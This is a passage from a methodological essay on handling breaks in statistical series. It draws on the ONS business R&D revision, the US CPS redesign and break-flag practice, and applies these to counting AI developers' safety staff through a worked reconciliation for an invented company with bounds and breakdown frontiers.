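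ONS also tried several variants, such as correcting every year separately or basing the factors on employment rather than the number of businesses. All of them produced a substantial increase, which is strong evidence that the old figures were much too low, but weaker evidence for any exact figure. ONS illustrates the uncertainty with a factor of 9/6. If the 9 could be anything from 8 to 10 and the 6 anything from 5 to 7, the factor could be anywhere from 1.14 to 2. The individual factors are therefore imprecise, though their errors partly cancel in the national total.

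### The assumption about earlier years

ONS used a ratio link, which carries the 2018 level to other years using the old growth rates. This multiplies every year from 2014 to 2020 by about 1.6, which assumes that the old survey missed the same proportion of R&D throughout. ONS chose this method partly because response rates had dropped during the pandemic, which made separate corrections for 2019 and 2020 unreliable. A question that identified R&D businesses had also changed in 2018, so earlier years weren't fully consistent with later ones.

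The proportion probably wasn't constant. *Spotlight on Quality Assessment* (2024), a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), attributes the problem to a 2015 tax change that gave smaller businesses more relief for R&D. More of them claimed it, and the old sample couldn't capture the increase. If that is right, the error was growing during the same years for which the back-cast assumed a constant proportion.

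Tax claims give a rough idea of how much the choice of link matters. Spending claimed under the scheme for small and medium-sized businesses rose from £6.5 billion in 2015–16 to £15.7 billion in 2020–21. The old survey put all business R&D at about £21 billion in 2015, so a ratio link adds about £12.5 billion, for a total of £33.5 billion. If the £16.1 billion missing in 2020 had grown as fast as those claims, only £6.7 billion would have been missing in 2015, and the total would have been about £27.7 billion. Business R&D would then have grown by 55% over the five years, rather than the 28% implied by the ratio link.

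The 55% is probably too high, because claims also rise when businesses hear about the scheme and claim for research they were already doing. But both histories end at the same £43 billion, so confidence in the corrected level for 2020 doesn't help us tell which history is right.

The revision raised Britain's R&D spending from 1.7% to 2.4% of GDP, according to a calculation by Josh Martin of the Bank of England, cited in *Keeping statistics meaningful and useful*. Mike Keoghan, then ONS's deputy head, wrote there that this moved Britain from near the bottom of international rankings to the middle and removed one of the main suspected causes of its weak productivity. It also brought spending into line with the government's 2.4% target. *Revised business R&D statistics* (2022), a post by the Campaign for Science and Engineering, discussed what this might mean for the target. An AI developer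 that had promised to keep a tenth of its staff on safety could likewise meet the promise by improving its records.

Users complained more about how ONS handled the change than about its direction. Several told the regulator that the uplift had surprised them, even though ONS had tried to announce it in advance. Academics outside the main statistical circles felt poorly informed, and many users wanted a detailed series for earlier years. Keoghan conceded that peer review wasn't enough for a revision this large and that ONS needed a better way to explain its size and consequences.

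### From a splice to a gap

ONS meant the uplift to be temporary. For 2022 it redesigned the survey and began sampling from the general business register instead of the old list. According to ONS, the sample rose from about 5,400 businesses to 38,500, then fell to about 20,000 from 2023, once the first results showed where R&D was concentrated.

In November 2022, at ONS's request, the regulator suspended the accreditation of the regional and industry figures, but not of the UK total. Its July 2024 review praised the new sample but required ONS to publish its questionnaire, make the guidance available, and better explain the uncertainty in the figures. At the time, ONS hoped to release a detailed back series within weeks.

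Two years later there was still no such series. *Business enterprise research and development (BERD) statistics*, a June 2026 letter from Ed Humpherson, the head of the regulator, restored full accreditation, but only for 2022 onwards. ONS then intended to publish figures back to 2014, again by starting from the corrected 2018 level and relying on the old growth rates, but didn't think the method would be robust any further back. The letter also mentions a draft article on why the approaches ONS had tried hadn't produced a credible series, and mixed reactions from users who had seen draft data.

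In November 2026 ONS stopped trying to revise the earlier years. Financial News' *UK business R&D rises 4.3% to £57.0bn* (2026) quotes its conclusion that it was "currently not possible to produce a comparable back series" in the detail required. ONS may try again once the new survey has run for longer. For now, its accredited figures start in 2022.

Stopping there seems sensible, because the 2018 correction rested on one year's ratios and was least certain in the regional and industry detail that users wanted most. Similarly, a compiler might be able to splice a developer's total safety headcount across a break but have no sound way to splice the alignment and evaluations headcounts separately.

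### Running old and new methods side by side

The 1994 redesign of the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, is an example of a well-prepared break in a data series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau wanted to replace the questionnaire and move interviewers from paper to computers. From July 1992 to December 1993, they tested the new version on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month while the official survey continued with the old one.

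In the first comparison, which covered a year, the new questionnaire gave an unemployment rate about half a percentage point higher than the old one. But the new questionnaire had gone to a separate sample of households, so the gap could have come from the samples as well as the questions. In January 1994 the agencies switched the official survey to the new questionnaire and, for the first months of the year, gave the old one to the separate sample. If the questions had caused the gap, the official survey should now have given the higher rate. The swap let analysts separate the two effects, and they found that the new questionnaire had raised the overall rate very little.

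The bureau left the earlier official unemployment rates as they were and warned users that figures from 1994 on weren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. Splicing the series after the first comparison would have added half a point to decades of figures, mostly in error. Some narrower measures did change a lot. The number of "discouraged workers", people who want a job but have given up looking, fell by about half, largely because the new definition was stricter.

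Someone studying AI developers from outside can copy part of this. A compiler who switches from counting by team name to counting by activity can continue the name-based count for another year or two and compare the two counts at several dates. If they differ by a steady proportion, that supports a ratio link, and if they differ by a steady number, that supports an additive one. But outsiders can't ask a company to keep its old teams while it tries out new ones. Once a developer has dissolved a team, nobody can count its members under the old arrangement, so the only overlap is whatever someone recorded beforehand.

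### Break flags and deliberate gaps

When agencies can't or don't want to adjust earlier figures, they mark the break. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, puts a "b" next to the first figure that isn't comparable with the one before, and OECD tables use a similar code. If 2022 is flagged, readers can compare 2020 with 2021 and 2022 with 2023, but shouldn't compare 2021 with 2022. The flag doesn't show the size or direction of the jump. It also tends to disappear when someone copies the numbers into a chart, so a chart of safety headcounts should also have a gap in the line at the break.

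Britain's innovation survey goes further and leaves out the earlier years. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK innovation survey 2025* (2026) compares its results only with surveys going back to 2008–2010, the first survey to draw its sample using a new industrial classification. The older reports are still available. The department also leaves out earlier results when a question changes. The 2023 survey began to ask businesses whether they cooperated with anyone before asking for details, and the answers came out somewhat different, so those results start in 2023.

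The department also checks the trend without a splice, by looking at businesses that answered all of the last three surveys. The share of businesses that were innovating fell from 36% in 2020–2022 to 34% in 2022–2024, and it also fell among 4,474 businesses that answered all three, so a changing mix of respondents can't be the whole explanation. Someone compiling safety headcounts can similarly calculate the trend for developers that appear in every year's count and show it next to the total for all developers.

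Some breaks in a series can be fixed by adding the earlier figures together. ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026) stopped showing UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, separately from the rest of government in its main table. The combined figure for 2024 was £4.7 billion. Comparing it with the £2.8 billion shown for government the year before gives growth of 68%, but adding the funder's £1.5 billion to the earlier figure reduces that to about 9%. ONS gives the combined figure for 2023 and keeps the old layout in an extra table. The same method works for a merger of two safety teams if the compiler has kept both earlier counts.

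### Rules for publishing a revised series

The old series should stay published, unaltered, next to the new one, just as old versions of a definition should. ONS keeps its pre-2022 R&D totals online, although they no longer have accredited status. The record of how an adjustment was made needs to be kept too. In 2020, after looking into doubts about its historical investment figures, ONS reported that it couldn't find the relevant evidence and that the main people responsible for the data had left.

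Each adjustment should have its own column, so that a reader who rejects one can remove it and keep the others. In the ratio-link example, the row for 2023 would show an old count of 40, an adjustment of +20 and a revised count of 60. In 2022 ONS corrected business R&D for missing firms and also adopted a new source for universities, which changed the total by a further £4.9 billion or so, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *R&D in UK economic strategy*. Someone who saw only the combined total might attribute the whole increase to small firms.

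Every version also needs a date, because a single year can acquire several figures:

| Year measured | Version | Business R&D (£ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Before the uplift | 26.9 |
| 2020 | September 2022, with the uplift | 43.0 |
| 2020 | November 2022, with revised survey returns | 44.0 |
| 2024 | November 2025 | 55.6 |
| 2024 | November 2026 | about 54.7 |

Mixing revised and unrevised figures produces false growth rates. Business R&D in 2025 was £57.0 billion, up 4.3% on the revised figure for 2024. Compared with the earlier 2024 figure of £55.6 billion in ONS's *Business enterprise research and development, UK* (2025), the rise would be only 2.5%.

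It helps to announce in advance how far back revisions will go. ONS normally revises the two years before the latest one, to include late survey returns and corrections. In November 2026 it also revised 2022, explaining that four years of consistent data had allowed more thorough checks. Two years would also suit a safety headcount, since staff often take months to update their profiles. The compiler should change older figures only after finding a mistake or new evidence, and should state the reason in the release.

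A compiler should leave a gap rather than splice in any of these situations:

- The two methods have no date in common, and the number of safety staff may have changed in between.
- The overlap depends on so few people that one or two mistakes would noticeably change the link.
- The event record suggests that the old method's error was growing or shrinking, but not by how much.
- The two methods measure different things, such as papers and staff.
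- The series would need several links in a row. If each has an independent error of 10%, three of them together have an error of about 17%.

McAleese's 2022 figures for AI developers cannot be linked to Olson's 2026 count, because nobody has counted the same companies on the same date using both methods.

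## A worked reconciliation for an invented developer

Because the AI developer in this example is invented, every member of its safety staff can be tracked. At the end of year 1 it has 1,000 employees, 120 of them in three teams it calls safety teams: Alignment (40 people), Risk Evaluation (20) and Usage Policy (60). It reorganizes in March of year 2. By the end of that year it has 1,500 employees, and the only team it calls a safety team is Safety Research, with 45 people.

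The name-based count has fallen from 120 to 45, or from 12% of staff to 3%. A newspaper could report that the company had cut its safety staff by more than 60%.

Everyone in this example works full time, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In year 1, the 120 people did only safety work, and nobody else at the company did any. Real companies are less tidy, so it's worth testing later how much the result depends on these assumptions.

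### Where the 120 people went

Saved profiles, job adverts and contributor lists show where each person was at the end of year 2:

| Year 1 team | Staff | To Safety Research | To Integrity | To post-training | To security and biology | Left the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 40 | 22 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Risk Evaluation | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Usage Policy | 60 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
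| New hires | – | 15 | 19 | – | – | – |
| **People at the end of year 2** | – | **45** | **70** | **8** | **9** | – |

The post-training team turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The eight people who joined it from Alignment spend about half their time training models to refuse dangerous requests and the rest on the product. The nine people from Risk Evaluation now work in the company's security and biology teams, but they still test whether models could help someone hack a computer system or make a biological weapon. The Integrity team writes and enforces rules for users, as Usage Policy did.

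The table leaves out anyone hired into post-training, security or biology, because the compiler traced only the old safety staff and the new members of Safety Research and Integrity. Some of those hires may also do safety work.

### Counting by activity

In the crosswalk, "narrow" is the extended tier of the safety definition (alignment research, evaluations and safeguards), and the broad count adds usage policy.

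| Group | Staff | Narrow | Added by broad | Not safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Year 1* | | | | |
| Alignment | 40 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk Evaluation | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Usage Policy | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| *Year 2* | | | | |
| Safety Research | 45 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Integrity | 70 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Former Alignment staff in post-training | 8 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Former Risk Evaluation staff in security and biology | 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

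The narrow count falls from 40 + 20 = 60 FTEs to 45 + 4 + 9 = 58. Usage policy grows from 60 to 70, so the broad count rises from 120 to 128. All the growth in the broad count comes from people who write and enforce rules for users, so it shouldn't reassure someone worried about alignment research.

Counting heads instead of FTEs would make the narrow series rise instead of fall. The eight people in post-training count as eight heads but only four FTEs, so narrow headcount rises from 60 to 62 while narrow FTE falls from 60 to 58. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), a British think tank's report on the civil service, uses FTE by default. FTE is also the better choice here because the reorganization turned full-time safety work into part-time safety work.

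The compiler can't reliably split the narrow count any further. Safety Research has 15 new hires, who might do alignment research, evaluations or both. Depending on what they do, alignment work could be from 26 to 41 FTEs, compared with 40 in year 1. Merging the two teams has made the more detailed series unusable until someone classifies the hires.

### Checking the flows

Comparing the counts with the flows of staff is a good way to catch mistakes:

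| | Broad | Narrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 120 | 60 |
| Left the company | −22 | −13 |
| Hires | +34 | +15 |
| Time moved to product work | −4 | −4 |
| **Year 2** | **128** | **58** |

Both columns match the crosswalk. If they hadn't, the compiler would probably have counted somebody twice or lost track of someone.

The published count fell by 75 while broad safety work grew by 8, so net reclassification in the accounting identity was −83. The reorganization accounts for 64 of the 83. The 51 people in Integrity, the nine testers and the four FTEs in post-training all dropped out of the name-based count while continuing their work. The other 19 are Integrity's new hires, who do safety work but never entered the count. The gap will therefore keep growing as long as Integrity does, even without another reorganization.

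Whether to correct for transfers depends on the question. The Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers* excludes smaller transfers between departments when it compares their size over time, while another edition of the analysis switched to including them. Both choices are reasonable, because a department that takes over 500 officials really is larger, although the government as a whole isn't. Similarly, Safety Research grew from zero to 45 people if transfers count, but only 15 of them were new to the company. Readers who don't know whether a figure includes transfers could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

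### Whether Integrity is the old Usage Policy team

Integrity accounts for 70 of the 83, so the broad result depends on whether Integrity is Usage Policy under a new name. The successor rules from employment statistics can help decide this, but the answer depends on when the compiler applies them.

Abowd and colleagues, in *LEHD Infrastructure Files and Creating Quarterly Workforce Indicators*, apply the 80% test to both the old employer's staff and the new one's. They use a similar measure for units within one employer, because companies in most states can choose how to divide their staff into units. This within-employer measure is a close precedent for reconciling headcounts when a company rearranges its teams.

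| Date of test | Share of Usage Policy that moved to Integrity | Share of Integrity that came from Usage Policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the transfer | 51 of 60 (85%) | 51 of 51 (100%) | Pass |
| End of year 2 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 51 of 70 (73%) | Fail |

Integrity passes the test on the day of the transfer and fails it nine months later, only because it has hired people since. The thirteenth hire pushes the share below 80%. A compiler who ran the test only at the end of the year might decide that Usage Policy had closed and that Integrity was a new product team. The broad count would then appear to fall from 120 to 58, when it actually rose.

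The German study by Hethey-Maier and Schmieder has the same difficulty because it compares each workplace's staff on 30 June with its staff a year earlier. Their rules would class Integrity as "unclear" based on its year-end figures. Safety Research drew its largest group, 22 of its 45 staff, from Alignment, and would count as a probable new workplace. Neither label helps much in counting safety staff, and Hethey-Maier and Schmieder consider any cut-off "ultimately arbitrary".

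The current rules in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Successor-Predecessor File (SPF)* are looser. If the old employer disappears, it is enough that a large share of its staff moved to the new one. Usage Policy disappeared and 85% of its staff moved to Integrity, so Integrity would qualify as its successor however many people it hired afterwards.

Using staff lists from within three months of the transfer would avoid most of the problem. If Integrity hired at a steady pace, it would have about six recruits by then, and 89% of its staff would still come from Usage Policy. Job adverts that list the same duties before and after the name change are the evidence that the team still does safety work.

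### Why a ratio link gives 341

A compiler who hadn't traced anyone might try to repair the series with a ratio link. At the end of year 2 the activity-based count is 128 and the name-based count is 45, a ratio of about 2.84. Applying that to year 1 gives:

**120 × 128/45 ≈ 341**

This would mean that more than a third of the company's 1,000 employees worked on safety in year 1, nearly three times the true number. An additive link gives 120 + 83 = 203, which is closer but still wrong. Both links adjust year 1 for an error that began only in March of year 2.

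The OECD's *Data and Metadata Presentation and Reporting Handbook* (2005) advises caution in applying such a coefficient to earlier years, because it is really valid only for the period when both series were compiled. Here the compiler has both counts at two dates, and the ratio between them is 1 at the end of year 1 and 2.84 at the end of year 2. No single ratio fits both dates, so the year 1 figure should stay at 120.

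The links aren't much safer for later years. Suppose that in year 3 Safety Research grows to 60 people and nothing else changes. The true broad count is then 143. The additive link also gives 143, but the ratio link gives 171. If Safety Research instead stays at 45 and Integrity shrinks from 70 to 40, both links still give 128, although the true count has fallen to 98, a drop that only a new count of Integrity would show.

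### Seventeen people whose time is uncertain

The least certain figures are the working hours of the eight people in post-training and the nine in security and biology. Let *a* be the share of the eight people's time that goes to safety, and *b* the same share for the nine. Then:

**narrow count = 45 + 8*a* + 9*b***

**broad count = 115 + 8*a* + 9*b***

The main estimate uses *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. If an outsider has little evidence for either number, it is more honest to let both vary from 0 to 1. The narrow count could then range from 45 to 62, and the broad count from 115 to 132.

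Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defends this kind of range as the natural starting point when data are missing. If a researcher knows nothing about the missing answers, the range for a proportion is as wide as the share of answers missing. In the narrow group, answers are missing for 17 of 62 people, or 27%. The group therefore spends between 73% and 100% of its time on safety, and multiplying these shares by 62 gives the same range of 45 to 62.

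The usual way to avoid a range is to assume that the missing cases resemble the known ones. Everyone in Safety Research works on safety full time, so under that assumption the other 17 people do too, and the narrow count is 62. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. It is especially doubtful here because the company moved these 17 people into teams that mainly do other things.

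The compiler can't be certain whether either count rose or fell, because the ranges include the year 1 figures of 60 and 120. The narrow count rises only if the 17 people do more than 15 FTEs of safety work. If the nine testers work on safety full time, the eight in post-training would have to spend more than three-quarters of their time on it. The broad count rises if the 17 do more than 5 FTEs, which the nine testers would probably exceed on their own. The compiler can fairly report that broad safety staff probably grew, but the narrow count is too close to call.

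More evidence can shrink the range. Suppose we estimate from job adverts that the eight people in post-training do between 2 and 6 FTEs of safety work in total, and from a contributor list that they do between 3 and 8. If both sources are right, the total must be between 3 and 6, which Manski calls an intersection bound. With the testers counted at full time, the narrow count would then be between 57 and 60, so it would have fallen or stayed the same. But if the contributor list credits people for a week's help, the lower limit of 3 may be too high.

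### What would have kept the share at 6%

The change in safety's share of staff is much clearer, because the company grew by half. The narrow share was 6% in year 1 and between 3.0% (45/1,500) and 4.1% (62/1,500) in year 2. Even if all 17 people work on safety full time, the narrow share fell by almost a third. The broad share fell too, from 12% to between 7.7% and 8.8%.

This conclusion could still be wrong if the compiler missed other safety staff. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, suggest starting from a conclusion and asking for the weakest assumptions that still support it. Keeping the narrow share at 6% of 1,500 employees would take 90 FTEs. The compiler can find at most 62, so at least 28 FTEs would have to be missing from the count, or 32 under the main estimate of 58.

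They are most likely to be among new hires in post-training, security and biology, the teams that absorbed the old safety staff. If those teams hired 100 people, more than a quarter would have to work on safety full time, or more than half at half time. That seems high for teams that mainly do other work, but it is possible, especially if the company expanded its testing for biological risks. A compiler who wants to be sure should start by reading those teams' job adverts.

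Missing staff in year 2 aren't the only possible error. Perhaps some of the 60 people in the year 1 narrow count were really doing product work. If *v* of them were, the number of uncounted FTEs that it would take in year 2 to keep the share level is:

***u* = 28 − 1.5*v***

Because the company grew to 1.5 times its year 1 size, each person removed from the year 1 count lowers the number needed in year 2 by 1.5.

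| People wrongly counted as safety in year 1 | Uncounted safety FTEs needed in year 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 28 |
| 4 | 22 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 19 | 0 |

Economists call this line a breakdown frontier. As *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains, it separates the combinations of errors under which a conclusion holds from those under which it fails. Two moderate errors together can therefore overturn the conclusion, just as one large error can. Ten misclassified people in year 1 and 13 missing FTEs in year 2 would be enough, and neither error seems implausible.

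But reaching the line wouldn't prove that the share stayed at 6%. The calculation starts from the upper limit of 62, so it also depends on all 17 uncertain people working on safety full time. Masten and Poirier call the evidence beyond the frontier inconclusive, and the evidence here is inconclusive too.

Uncounted staff in year 1 would have the opposite effect. If the security and biology teams had ten people doing safety work before the reorganization, the true year 1 share was 7%, and matching it in year 2 would take 43 uncounted FTEs. A compiler who looks for missing staff in year 2 should therefore look just as hard in year 1.

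### The published table and note

The published version can be short:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Range for year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All employees | 1,000 | 1,500 | – |
| People in teams called safety | 120 | 45 (b) | – |
| Broad safety work, FTE | 120 | 128 | 115–132 |
| Narrow safety work, FTE | 60 | 58 | 45–62 |
| Broad share of employees | 12.0% | 8.5% | 7.7–8.8% |
| Narrow share of employees | 6.0% | 3.9% | 3.0–4.1% |

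The (b) marks a break in the series. OECD's handbook recommends explaining when and why a break occurred, how concepts or methods differ before and after it, and, if possible, how large its effect is. The explanation should also state whether the change is a one-off with limited implications for the series.

A compiler should also report how many people they traced. ONS lists similar response rates for its figures on public employees, with 100% for the Civil Service, 96% for local authorities and 95% for public corporations and similar bodies. A compiler who had traced only 90 of the 120 safety staff would need wider ranges than those given here.

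The detailed tracing table should stay in the working file because it shows a group of three people leaving Risk Evaluation, and the minimum for a published group is five. The nine testers also need to stay in one group, because dividing them between security and biology would leave at least one group with fewer than five.

A suitable note might read:

The break in series marked (b) dates from March of year 2, when the company renamed Usage Policy, closed Alignment and Risk Evaluation, and created Safety Research. Name-based counts before and after that date aren't comparable, and the year 2 count omits an estimated 83 FTEs of broad safety work. Although this was a single reorganization, the gap will change as the renamed team grows or shrinks. The FTE rows follow definition 1.0 in both years and count people by the work they do, including those who moved to other teams. "Narrow" covers alignment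 research, evaluations and safeguards, and "broad" adds usage policy. The compiler traced all 120 people on the year 1 safety teams, using saved profiles, job adverts and contributor lists. The main estimate counts eight people in post-training as half time on safety and nine in security and biology as full time. The ranges run from all 17 spending none of their time on safety to all 17 spending all of it. They don't allow for safety staff the compiler failed to find or for mistakes in the year 1 count. If the year 1 count is right, keeping the narrow share at 6% would take at least 28 more FTEs of narrow safety work in year 2.
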